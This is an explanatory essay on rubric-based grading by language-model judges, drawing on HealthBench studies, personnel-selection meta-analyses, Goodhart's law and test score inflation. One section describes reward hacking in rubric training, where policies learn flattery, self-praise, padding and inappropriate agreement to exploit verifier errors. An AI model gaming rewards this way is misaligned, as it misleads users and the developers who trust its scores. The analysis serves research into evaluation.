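# Do rubrics make language model judgments more honest, or only gameable in a different way?

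## What is a rubric-based evaluation, and what would an honest judgment be?

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for marking a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and in recent years developers of language models have used them to tell one model how to grade another's answers. A language model that scores or compares answers is called a model judge. Developers turned to model judges because many questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether advice about a sore knee was sound, and the doctors who could are slow and expensive. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe three uses for these grades: measuring how well models perform, improving models through training, and producing or labelling data. They also argue that people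 have adopted model judges without first properly checking whether the grades mean what users take them to mean.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

The simplest method is to ask the judge for one overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version as a baseline. The judge receives a question and an answer and returns a whole number from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), with no guidance on what makes an answer good.

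A judge can also receive two answers and choose the better one. The format matters even when the answers stay the same. *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of whether judges can recognise an appropriate use of a user's personal history, gave the same five judges 403 matched pairs of answers in both formats. When the judges scored each answer alone, from 1 to 5, they rated the right one higher in 63.0% of pairs and gave both the same score in 35.9%. When they saw the two answers side by side, they chose the right one 89.0% of the time. The order of the answers can sway this choice, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders, and the judges chose the same answer 90.5% of the time.

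In the remaining format, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion of a rubric. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the judge is called separately for each criterion and writes a short critique, then a verdict of true or false. Other set-ups use less compute by putting all the criteria into one call, and some replace true or false with a rating from 0 to 10. Separate calls are meant to reduce the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, makes separate calls the default for this reason.

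A judge given a rubric doesn't necessarily return a separate verdict on each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues tested two versions. In one, the judge marked each criterion and a formula combined the marks, which makes an analytic judgment. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and returned a single number from 1 to 10, which is still a holistic judgment because it gives one overall verdict. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric "atomic" if every item is a yes-or-no question. Most of the rubrics discussed below are atomic.

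### A rubric for one medical question

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' training data is about a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? In the reference answer, the full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast has its own risks. GPT-4o, a language model, used that answer to write seven criteria, shortened here.

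| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the right formula for the full dose | +5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | +5 |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | +4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | +3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | +3 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | +2 |
| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too fast | −1 |

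The six items with positive weights are presence criteria, meaning that an answer earns points for containing something. The item with the negative weight works as an absence criterion, because an answer scores higher if it avoids the fault.

To turn such verdicts into one number, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule:

score = (weights of the positive criteria met + absolute weights of the negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

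The result always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a smaller rubric for the bicarbonate question has three criteria: +5 for recommending the cautious first dose, +3 for showing the calculation, and −4 for claiming that a rapid full correction is harmless. The absolute values of the weights add up to 12. Answer A recommends the cautious dose, doesn't show the calculation, and doesn't make the false claim. It earns 5 points for the dose and 4 for avoiding the claim, so it scores 9/12 = 0.75. Answer B recommends the dose and shows the calculation, but also makes the false claim. It earns 5 points for the dose, 3 for the calculation and none for the third criterion, so it scores 8/12 = 0.67.

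Answer A wins only because someone gave the fault a weight of 4. With a weight of 2, Answer B would lead by 0.80 to 0.70 despite its dangerous sentence. Under the original weights, an empty answer would still score 4/12 = 0.33 because it avoids the fault.

Other systems subtract penalties from the points earned and divide by the positive weights alone. Under that convention, Answer A gets 5/8, Answer B gets 4/8 and the empty answer gets zero. For any one question, the two conventions rank answers identically unless a score is floored at zero, because both scores increase with points earned minus penalties. They can produce different rankings when someone averages scores over many questions.

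The weights printed in a rubric aren't always the ones used in training. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models with the formula, they replaced the numbers in the table with a fixed value for each category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the bicarbonate rubric, this raises the missing warning from about 4% of the total weight to about 17%.

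### HealthBench, a rubric benchmark in use

The most prominent rubric benchmark in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them model-generated. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians had practised across 60 countries. The standard judge is GPT-4.1, which uses a separate call for each criterion to decide whether the answer meets it.

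Most rubric criteria describe content that a response should include. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to 3,474 AI-written summaries from Google's search results. Of the criteria, 28,962 described content to include and 12,218 described content to avoid.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies now cite HealthBench scores in the documents that accompany new models. The study used three judges from different companies to grade 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that bear on mental health. Scores ran from 0.176 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to 0.627 for Kimi K2.6. The judges put the models in nearly the same order but differed in severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 0.077 above the average of 0.524, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 0.045 below it. On the full benchmark, *MeditronFO* (2026) found that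 Gemma-4-31B graded one model 6.9 percentage points higher than OpenAI's own published score. A HealthBench score therefore depends on the judge as well as the answer and the rubric, so comparing scores from different judges is a mistake.

HealthBench's scoring is also compensatory, meaning that points earned on some criteria make up for points missed on others, as they did for Answer B. *ClinConsensus* is stricter and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria overall but scored 32.9% under that rule.

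### From a score to a reward

A benchmark uses the score only to describe an answer, but training uses it as a rubric reward, the signal that shapes later answers. The model under training, known as the policy, writes several answers to the same question. A model judge acting as verifier marks each answer against the rubric, and the formula turns the marks into scores. The training algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers for each question, and Zhang and colleagues sampled eight. One of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations has six answers at 0.8, one at 0.6 and one at 0. The average is 0.675, so training would make the six more likely, the answer at 0.6 slightly less likely and the answer at 0 much less likely. If all eight had tied, the policy would have learned nothing from the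 group. Gunjal and colleagues report that this kind of training beats training on a single overall score, but the policy can also learn every systematic error in the verifier's marks.

### What would make a verdict honest?

Honesty in people usually means saying what one believes, but nobody knows how to check that for a model judge. As a working definition, a judgment is honest if the verdict follows from the evidence under the stated standard and does not change with who asks, what they hope to hear, or who wrote the answer. Suppose a doctor writes, "I gave him the full 780 mEq, please confirm that was right." The judge should reach the same verdict on whether an answer recommends the cautious first dose as it would for a student with no stake in the matter. This test does not show whether the judge is lying or sincere.

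The words "under the stated standard" matter because some standards depend on who is asking. The general guidance behind *ClinConsensus* includes using plain language for lay readers and clinical terms for professionals. Under a criterion like that, the same paragraph can pass for one reader and fail for another, and both verdicts can be honest.

The closest published match to this definition is in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which sets two conditions for a valid judge. The judge must change its verdict when an edit changes the correct verdict, and must keep its verdict when the edit doesn't. The conditions are independent, so meeting one is no evidence of meeting the other. The researchers tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the style. Others changed the substance, such as by replacing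 a claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" with a claim that it does so in all basins, and human annotators decided which way each of these substantive edits should move the verdict. The judges were set to keep their verdicts on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits, and they did so on 94.5%, but they changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Such a judge would look impartial in any test that varied only the asker's name or hopes, so the definition also needs its clause about evidence.

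Those two numbers also illustrate an older distinction from the social sciences, between reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated judgments, or different judges, give the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg and then 74 kg a minute later is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues measured reliability by running a judge five times on the same answer and criterion and counting how often the verdicts matched. Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is reliable but not valid because it gives the same result whatever the temperature. Chehbouni and colleagues connect reliability with random error and validity with systematic error. Averaging over more judgments reduces only the random error.

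Validity is the harder of the two to test. Researchers usually check whether a judge agrees with human raters, but that check is only as good as the raters' standard. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers had used one popular set of human-rated news summaries to validate model judges. The human raters had scored "fluency" from 1 to 5 using a written definition, while some of the model judges used a different definition or none, on scales that ranged from 1–3 to 1–100.

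Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it stands for, or while making it worse. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will get short calls, some of which end before the caller's problem is solved. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names flattery, self-praise and padding as the typical forms in rubric training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compare reward hacking to overfitting, because a rubric is one estimate of what a good answer looks like, and a policy that trains hard enough against it will also learn its mistakes.

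Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A verifier may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or every verdict may be correct but the rubric may leave out something important, such as whether the answer overstates its certainty. They look for such omissions with rubric-free judging, in which strong judges assess the answers without seeing the training rubric.

The honesty of a judge's verdicts is separate from the honesty of the answers those verdicts produce. A verifier can apply every point of a poor rubric honestly and still train a policy to give thorough but misleading answers. The same distinction applies to agreement. Agreement bias is a judge's tendency to side with a view because a user or author holds it, or to reward answers that do so. An answer shows inappropriate agreement when it endorses a claim that, given the evidence, it should correct or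 qualify. A judge without agreement bias may still train a policy to agree inappropriately if nothing in the rubric penalizes it.

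## Does structure make human judges more accurate and less biased?

Psychologists compared structured and unstructured judgment for decades before anyone gave a rubric to a language model. Much of their evidence comes from job interviews, because an employer can score a candidate and find out a year later how well that person does the job. People who mark essays or medical advice rarely get such a direct test of whether their scores are valid.

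### What structure consists of

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems worth asking and forms an overall impression. A structured interview restricts that freedom, but researchers use "structured" for quite different sets of restrictions. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) uses a list of 15 components that co-author Michael Campion helped draw up in 1997. Seven govern what the interviewer asks, and eight govern how the interviewer evaluates the answers.

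Four of the components have close counterparts in rubric grading. The last column shows how often each appeared in 104 interviews described in research from 1997 to 2010.

| Component | Counterpart in rubric grading | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions for every candidate | The same criteria for every answer | 74% |
| Rating scales that define each score | A definition of what meets a criterion | 66% |
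| A separate rating for each answer or dimension | A separate verdict on each criterion | 71% |
| Combination by a fixed rule | The weighted score | 11% |

The average interview had about six of the 15 components. Only about one in nine used a fixed rule to combine the ratings, so research on "structured interviews" mostly tests the questions and scales. Psychologists studied fixed rules separately, with clearer results.

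### How well interviews predict job performance

McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled 245 correlations from studies of 86,311 people. They estimated that interview scores had a correlation with job performance of .44 for structured interviews and .33 for unstructured ones, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimates to .42 and .19. Structured interviews still had the highest estimate of any selection method they compared, ahead of job knowledge tests (.40) and tests of cognitive ability (.31).

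Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher interview score. With a worthless interview, the employer would pick the better worker 50% of the time. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .19 raises that to about 56%, and .42 raises it to about 64%. Structure more than doubles the improvement over a coin toss, but the employer still picks the worse worker more than a third of the time.

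The unstructured interviews in these studies were probably better than the usual kind. McDaniel and colleagues point out that researchers can't calculate a correlation without a score, so even the "unstructured" interviewers had to fill in some rating form, which most private employers don't ask for.

### Why the 2022 estimates are lower

Before 2022, the usual figures were .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published them in 1998, using the part of McDaniel's data in which supervisors had rated employees purely for research. The raw correlations in those studies were .28 and .21, and two statistical corrections raised them to .51 and .38.

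The first correction accounts for random error in supervisors' ratings, which makes the relationship between interviews and performance look weaker than it is. Researchers divide the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of .60, the unstructured figure becomes .21 ÷ √.60 = .27, and the structured figure becomes .37.

The second correction adjusts for range restriction. Among professional basketball players, height may seem to matter little because nearly all short players have already dropped out. Similarly, if a firm hires only people who did well in the interview, their scores fall in a narrow range, which shrinks the correlation. Researchers estimate what the correlation would have been among all applicants. This step raised .37 to .51 and .27 to .38.

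Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to where researchers applied it. Range restriction can be severe in studies that interview applicants and follow those who get the job. Other studies interview current employees, whom the firm hired by some other method. Their interview scores should be spread out almost as widely as applicants' scores would be. If the firm hired more than one applicant in ten, and its old method correlated no more than .50 with the new interview, the spread shrinks by at most 10%. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues added in 2023 that about 80% of the studies in such meta-analyses use current employees. McDaniel and colleagues had estimates of range restriction from only 14 studies, but applied the resulting correction to every study in their meta-analysis.

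Without that correction, the estimates from McDaniel's data fall to .37 with structure and .27 without it. Sackett and colleagues then combined them with a newer meta-analysis, whose figures were .45 and .18 after similar adjustments, to get weighted averages of .42 and .19. The advantage of structure grew from .13 to .23 because of the newer studies. In McDaniel's data alone, the change of method would have narrowed it slightly, to .10.

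### The case that structure adds little

Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013), in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from McDaniel's data. They argued that firms almost never hire on an interview score alone, so the restriction works indirectly, through the qualities that the interview is trying to measure. That calls for a different formula:

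u(true) = √[(u(observed)² − (1 − r)) ÷ r]

Here u(observed) is the spread of interview scores among employees as a fraction of the spread among applicants, r is the interview's reliability, and u(true) is the same fraction after removing random error from the scores. Oh and colleagues set u(observed) at .68 for both types of interview. This gives a u(true) of .60 for structured interviews, which have a reliability of .84, and .49 for unstructured interviews, which have a reliability of .71. A smaller u(true) leads to a larger upward correction, so the correction raises the validity of unstructured interviews more. Both types ended up with a validity of about .56.

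They then checked for publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. They looked for a lopsided pattern in the published results and filled in the studies that seemed to be missing. This added 19 studies of structured interviews and none of unstructured ones, which lowered the structured estimate to .45.

| Estimate for job performance | Structured | Unstructured |
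|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation, research ratings only | .28 | .21 |
| Schmidt and Hunter, after both corrections | .51 | .38 |
| McDaniel and colleagues, all ratings | .44 | .33 |
| Oh and colleagues, indirect restriction | .56 | .56 |
| Oh and colleagues, with publication bias | .45 | .56 |
| Sackett and colleagues | .42 | .19 |

Sackett and colleagues have the better argument on range restriction. The reversal depends on applying .68 to every study, including the many studies of existing employees. In their 2023 reply to a critique by Oh and two co-authors, Sackett and colleagues agreed that restriction can matter in such studies if the firm hired one applicant in ten or fewer, using a method that correlated above .70 with the interview. They found it implausible that the average study met those conditions.

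The publication bias is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the disputed formula. Before any correction for range restriction, adjusting for studies presumed missing lowers the correlation for structured interviews from .27 to .20, compared with .19 for unstructured ones. Nobody can confirm that those studies exist, and Oh and colleagues treat the adjustment as a test of how fragile the estimate is. The adjustment also covers only McDaniel's data, not the newer studies behind the 2022 figures. Still, the true advantage of structure could be well below .23.

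Structured interviews also did no better at predicting training performance. McDaniel and colleagues estimated correlations of .34 for structured interviews and .36 for unstructured ones. The comparison is lopsided because a single study from 1947 supplied about four-fifths of the people in the unstructured group. Still, it doesn't support the idea that structure improves predictions of every outcome.

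Part of the benefit seems to come from reliability. When two interviewers watched the same interview, their ratings correlated at .68 on average if it was unstructured and .84 if it was structured. Oh and colleagues cite a calculation that the average rating from three or four unstructured interviews predicts performance as well as one structured interview. Averaging reduces random error, so a firm with enough interviewers could get much of the benefit without structure. Model judges are cheap to run several times, so averaging is more practical for them than for employers.

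Structured interviews also vary widely around the average. In *Structured interviews* (2023), Huffcutt and Murphy point out that Sackett's estimate is .42 plus or minus .24, which means the true correlation should lie between .18 and .66 in about 80% of settings. At the bottom of that range, a structured interview is no better than the average unstructured one. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest several causes, including the choice of components and the wording of the questions. "Tell me about a time you dealt with an angry client" might lead one candidate to describe a typical day and another to describe a career highlight. They also suspect that fluent speakers score well in interviews for jobs where fluency hardly matters, such as tax accounting.

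### Combining the evidence by rule or by impression

Separate scores still have to be combined into a decision. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways to do this. In the clinical method, a person thinks the evidence over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation gives the answer. In the terms used for model judges, the clinical method produces a holistic judgment and the mechanical method an analytic one.

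Paul Meehl started the modern debate in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which examined about 20 studies comparing experts with formulas at predicting outcomes such as reoffending and success in training. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies in health and human behaviour, which found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6–16%, while the two were about equal in the rest.

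The gap was wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. Each study compared an expert and a formula on the same candidates, and the formula never used information the expert lacked.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert impression |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
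| Promotion and advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Students' grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations well, and often had more information than the formula. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring three applicants in ten would lose about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system if it let experts combine the scores. But the evidence base is small, and the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest statistical adjustment. In one study of 38 students, the faculty's ratings beat the formula by .74 to .54.

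Kuncel and colleagues attribute much of experts' disadvantage against a formula that uses the same facts to inconsistency. An interviewer may give great weight to past achievements for one candidate and much less for the next. Such adjustments generally add more error than insight into the individual case. When researchers build a statistical model of an expert's own past judgments, with the same average weights applied to every case, the model usually predicts better than the expert does.

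The weights matter less than one might expect. In a 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes showed that formulas with equal weights can also outperform experts, as long as each factor counts in the right direction. Doctors use equal weights in the Apgar score for newborns. They score heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour from 0 to 2 each and add the points.

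Dawes's result is consistent with the bicarbonate example, in which halving one weight reversed the order of two answers. His result concerns average accuracy over many cases, and it holds best when the factors tend to rise and fall together. A rubric that includes a rare but dangerous fault is different because most answers avoid the fault, so its weight hardly affects the average but determines the score of the few answers that contain it.

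More information can even make an expert's prediction worse. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked students to predict other students' grades. They had useful background information, such as earlier grades, and some also interviewed the students whose grades they were predicting. In some interviews, the person answering secretly followed a random rule instead of telling the truth. Interviewers still formed confident impressions, and their predictions were less accurate than those made without an interview. Dana and colleagues attribute this to "sensemaking", the ability to find a coherent story in almost any set of answers, and to "dilution", in which useless information distracts from useful information. In a further study, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

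That preference helps explain why the research has changed practice so little. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) describe the advantage of fixed rules as a robust finding that practitioners and policymakers rarely apply.

### Rubrics in the classroom

Teachers' marking is a closer parallel to model judges, because teachers also apply written criteria to finished work. In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*. They found that rubrics made marking more reliable, especially when the rubrics scored each dimension separately, were specific to the topic, and came with sample answers or training for the markers. Even with rubrics, two markers gave exactly the same score only 55–75% of the time in most of the studies that measured this, though they were usually within one point.

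Jonsson and Svingby found less encouraging results on validity, and concluded that a rubric does not by itself make a judgment valid. A rubric can make markers agree simply by directing them to things that are easy to see. If a history rubric awarded a point for every correct date, two teachers would agree almost perfectly on the score, but they would learn little from it about whether a pupil understood why the war began.

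Later reviewers found a similar gap in the evidence. In *A review of rubric use in higher education*, Reddy and Andrade report that rubrics tend to lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, but they ask for more research on validity. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) note that criticism of rubrics has grown along with the evidence for them.

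The best format also depends on the purpose. According to guidance from Ontario's higher education council, HEQCO (2020), analytic rubrics are often more accurate for identifying an individual student's strengths and needs. Holistic rubrics are easier and cheaper for describing a whole population. By that reasoning, holistic scores might be enough for a developer who wants to rank 20 models on average, but the case for analytic scores is stronger in training, which rewards or penalises each answer.

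### Halo effects and bias against groups

Scoring qualities separately is useful only if judges rate each one independently of the others. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike studied how army officers rated their subordinates on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. For one set of three raters, scores for physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men's actual qualities, and blamed the officers' general impression of each man, which he called a halo.

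Correlations alone can't show how much of the pattern is halo, since some good qualities do go together. But halo is a risk for any rubric. If one impression determines all seven marks on a seven-item rubric, the total counts one opinion seven times, and a fixed rule for combining the marks can't correct that. The halo effect also weakens the interview research, because most of its measures of job performance are supervisors' ratings. McDaniel and colleagues cite several studies in which ratings made for official appraisals showed more halo than ratings made only for research.

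One defence is to rate each answer before hearing the next. The best evidence for it is indirect and comes from research on bias against groups. Levashina and colleagues cite a 1998 meta-analysis of 31 studies in which Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly lower interview ratings than white applicants. The average gap was .32 standard deviations in interviews with little structure and .23 in highly structured ones, a reduction of a little over a quarter.

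Levashina and colleagues then ran their own meta-analysis, limited to interviews with some structure. In studies from before 1996, minority and female applicants scored .20 standard deviations lower than others. In later studies, the difference was almost zero (−.02, slightly in their favour). The two groups of studies used about the same number of structural components, but interviewers in the older studies more often rated applicants at the end of the interview, when a general impression had had time to form.

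This is suggestive, but hiring changed in many other ways over the same decades. The later result also rests on only ten studies, and three of them supplied more than 99% of the people. A gap in ratings also doesn't measure bias directly, since it doesn't show how qualified the applicants were.

Levashina and colleagues report that in an experiment on bias against overweight applicants, standard questions reduced the bias, but it disappeared only when the interviewers also had a structured way to evaluate the answers. Structure protects less well against candidates who manage the impression they make, which almost all candidates do to some extent.

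### Scoring first, judging last

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony applied these lessons to business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Suppose a company is considering buying a competitor. Under their proposal, the managers first list the dimensions that matter, such as the price, the quality of the technology and the risk of losing key staff. Someone then scores each dimension on the facts, independently of the others. The managers discuss whether to go ahead only after all the scores are in. The delay is meant to stop early enthusiasm for the deal from influencing every score, although it won't help if someone chose the dimensions to favour the deal.

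The last step is a judgment rather than a formula, which seems to conflict with the research on fixed rules. Kahneman's reason comes from an interview he designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time. When they complained that this turned them into robots, Kahneman let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls that this final score predicted performance as well as the sum of the six ratings did, and that both predicted it much better than the old unstructured interview.

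Assessment centres offer a less favourable comparison. Trained assessors watch candidates perform work exercises, typically score them on several dimensions, and then agree on an overall rating. Kuncel and colleagues compared the results of two large meta-analyses. Ratings calculated by formula from the dimension scores had a correlation of .45 with job performance, compared with .37 for the assessors' overall ratings. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the gap is only approximate. But it suggests that an overall impression can lose some of the accuracy in the separate scores, even when judges form it after those scores.

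## What do people do when they know the criteria they are scored on?

Research on interviews and marking is mostly about how well judges score the answers people happen to give. But people change their answers when they know how they will be scored. Some do better work as a result, while others only learn to get higher scores.

### Effort moves to what the reward covers

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

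Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends 10 hours a week on basic skills, which the test measures, and 10 hours on reasoning, which it doesn't. When offered a bonus for high scores, the teacher spends more time on basic skills. The extra work is tiring, so the teacher drops one hour of reasoning for every two hours added to basic skills. Suppose also that an hour of basic skills is worth 1 unit to the pupils and an hour of reasoning is worth 3.

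| Bonus | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Small | 14 | 8 | 14 + 24 = 38 |
| Large | 18 | 6 | 18 + 18 = 36 |

With the large bonus, the teacher works 24 hours instead of 20 and spends 80% more time on the tested skills, but the pupils are 10% worse off. If an hour of reasoning were worth only 1 unit, the same bonus would raise the pupils' total from 20 to 24 units. In this example, the bonus harms pupils whenever an hour of reasoning is worth more than twice as much as an hour of basic skills.

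If the test contains no random error, the model's formula for the best bonus rate simplifies to:

best rate = B₁ − (B₂ × d)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and d is how much unmeasured effort each unit of measured effort displaces. Here the result is 1 − (3 × 0.5) = −0.5, so the school shouldn't pay a bonus. But d can be negative if work on one task makes the other easier. For example, a teacher who prepares a good lesson on fractions may already have done half the preparation for a lesson on reasoning. The best bonus is then higher than the value of the measured task alone would justify.

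Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result. A homeowner could pay a builder extra for finishing on time, but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without any such care, and an hour of work takes the builder the same effort whichever task it goes to. Then any bonus for speed, however small, draws all the builder's effort to speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage. The result depends on people doing some work, and doing it as asked, without a bonus.

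Under the model, measuring more of the job is better, which supports using a detailed rubric over a crude score. But an answer still earns nothing for a quality the rubric omits, and a longer rubric doesn't help if that quality is the essential one.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known laws describe what happens to the measure itself, and the first comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and those the banks had chosen as targets seemed to have broken down the most.

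Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation rather than a deeper theory. Marilyn Strathern's more familiar wording from 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a stronger claim, since Goodhart spoke only of a tendency. Goodhart adds that authorities like to show they have met their targets, so they may overlook signs that someone is manipulating the numbers.

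Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, proposed the second law in the 1970s while writing about how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. Some police departments inflated it by recording complaints only after they had solved the crime. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed. This corrupted the justice system as well as the number, because the burglars who confessed to the most crimes got the best deals.

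### Test scores that rise faster than learning

Schools provide the best measurements of the problem. A test covers only a small sample of a subject. *Using Student Assessments for Educational Accountability* (Koretz, 1996) gives the example of a vocabulary test, in which about 40 words can stand for the thousands that a person might know. If a teacher drills pupils on those 40 words, their scores will rise much faster than their vocabulary. Researchers call this score inflation. They look for it by comparing the results with those from a second test of the same subject that teachers have little reason to prepare for.

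*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examined a large, poor urban school district in the United States that had replaced its standard test after 1986. In the last year of the old test, third-graders at the median school scored 4.25 in maths, roughly the level of an average pupil a few months into fourth grade. The median fell to 3.7 when the new test was introduced, then climbed to 4.3 by 1990.

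The researchers then gave the old test again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median score was 3.83, about four months of schooling below the 1986 result. Adjusted for the age of the tests' norms, pupils' scores were about six months lower on the old test than on the new one. In five schools, the gap was a year or more.

Low effort is an unlikely explanation for pupils' lower scores on the old test, which didn't count. The researchers gave some of them a parallel version of the new test, also without consequences, and the scores came within a month of the official ones. This also suggests that teachers had prepared pupils more for the new test's general style and content than for particular questions. The reading results were less clear. Reading scores on the old test had also fallen by four months since 1986, but the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990. Scores on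 the new test had hardly risen since its introduction, so there was less gain that could have been inflated.

The gap was larger in Texas, where test results affected teachers' evaluations and pupils' graduation. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that has no consequences for pupils or teachers. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by .31 to .49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but only by .13 to .15 on NAEP. These gains would have moved a pupil from the middle of the distribution to between the 62nd and 69th percentiles on the state test, but only to about the 55th or 56th on NAEP. The gap between Black and white pupils shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP.

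Some of the improvement in Texas was real. Fourth-graders' maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, although the gains on the state test were even larger.

One possible remedy is a better test. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that teachers didn't spend time on higher-order thinking when tests covered only simple skills, as the multitask model would predict. Reformers called for tests "worth teaching to", with open-ended tasks matched to the curriculum. Kentucky tried this in the 1990s. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found in 1998 that fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's test had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's NAEP scores hadn't improved. Koretz told Education Week in 2008 that scores can become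 inflated even when a test covers exactly the right material, if teachers neglect other material that matters. This is discouraging for rubrics, because Kentucky's graders also applied written criteria to open-ended work.

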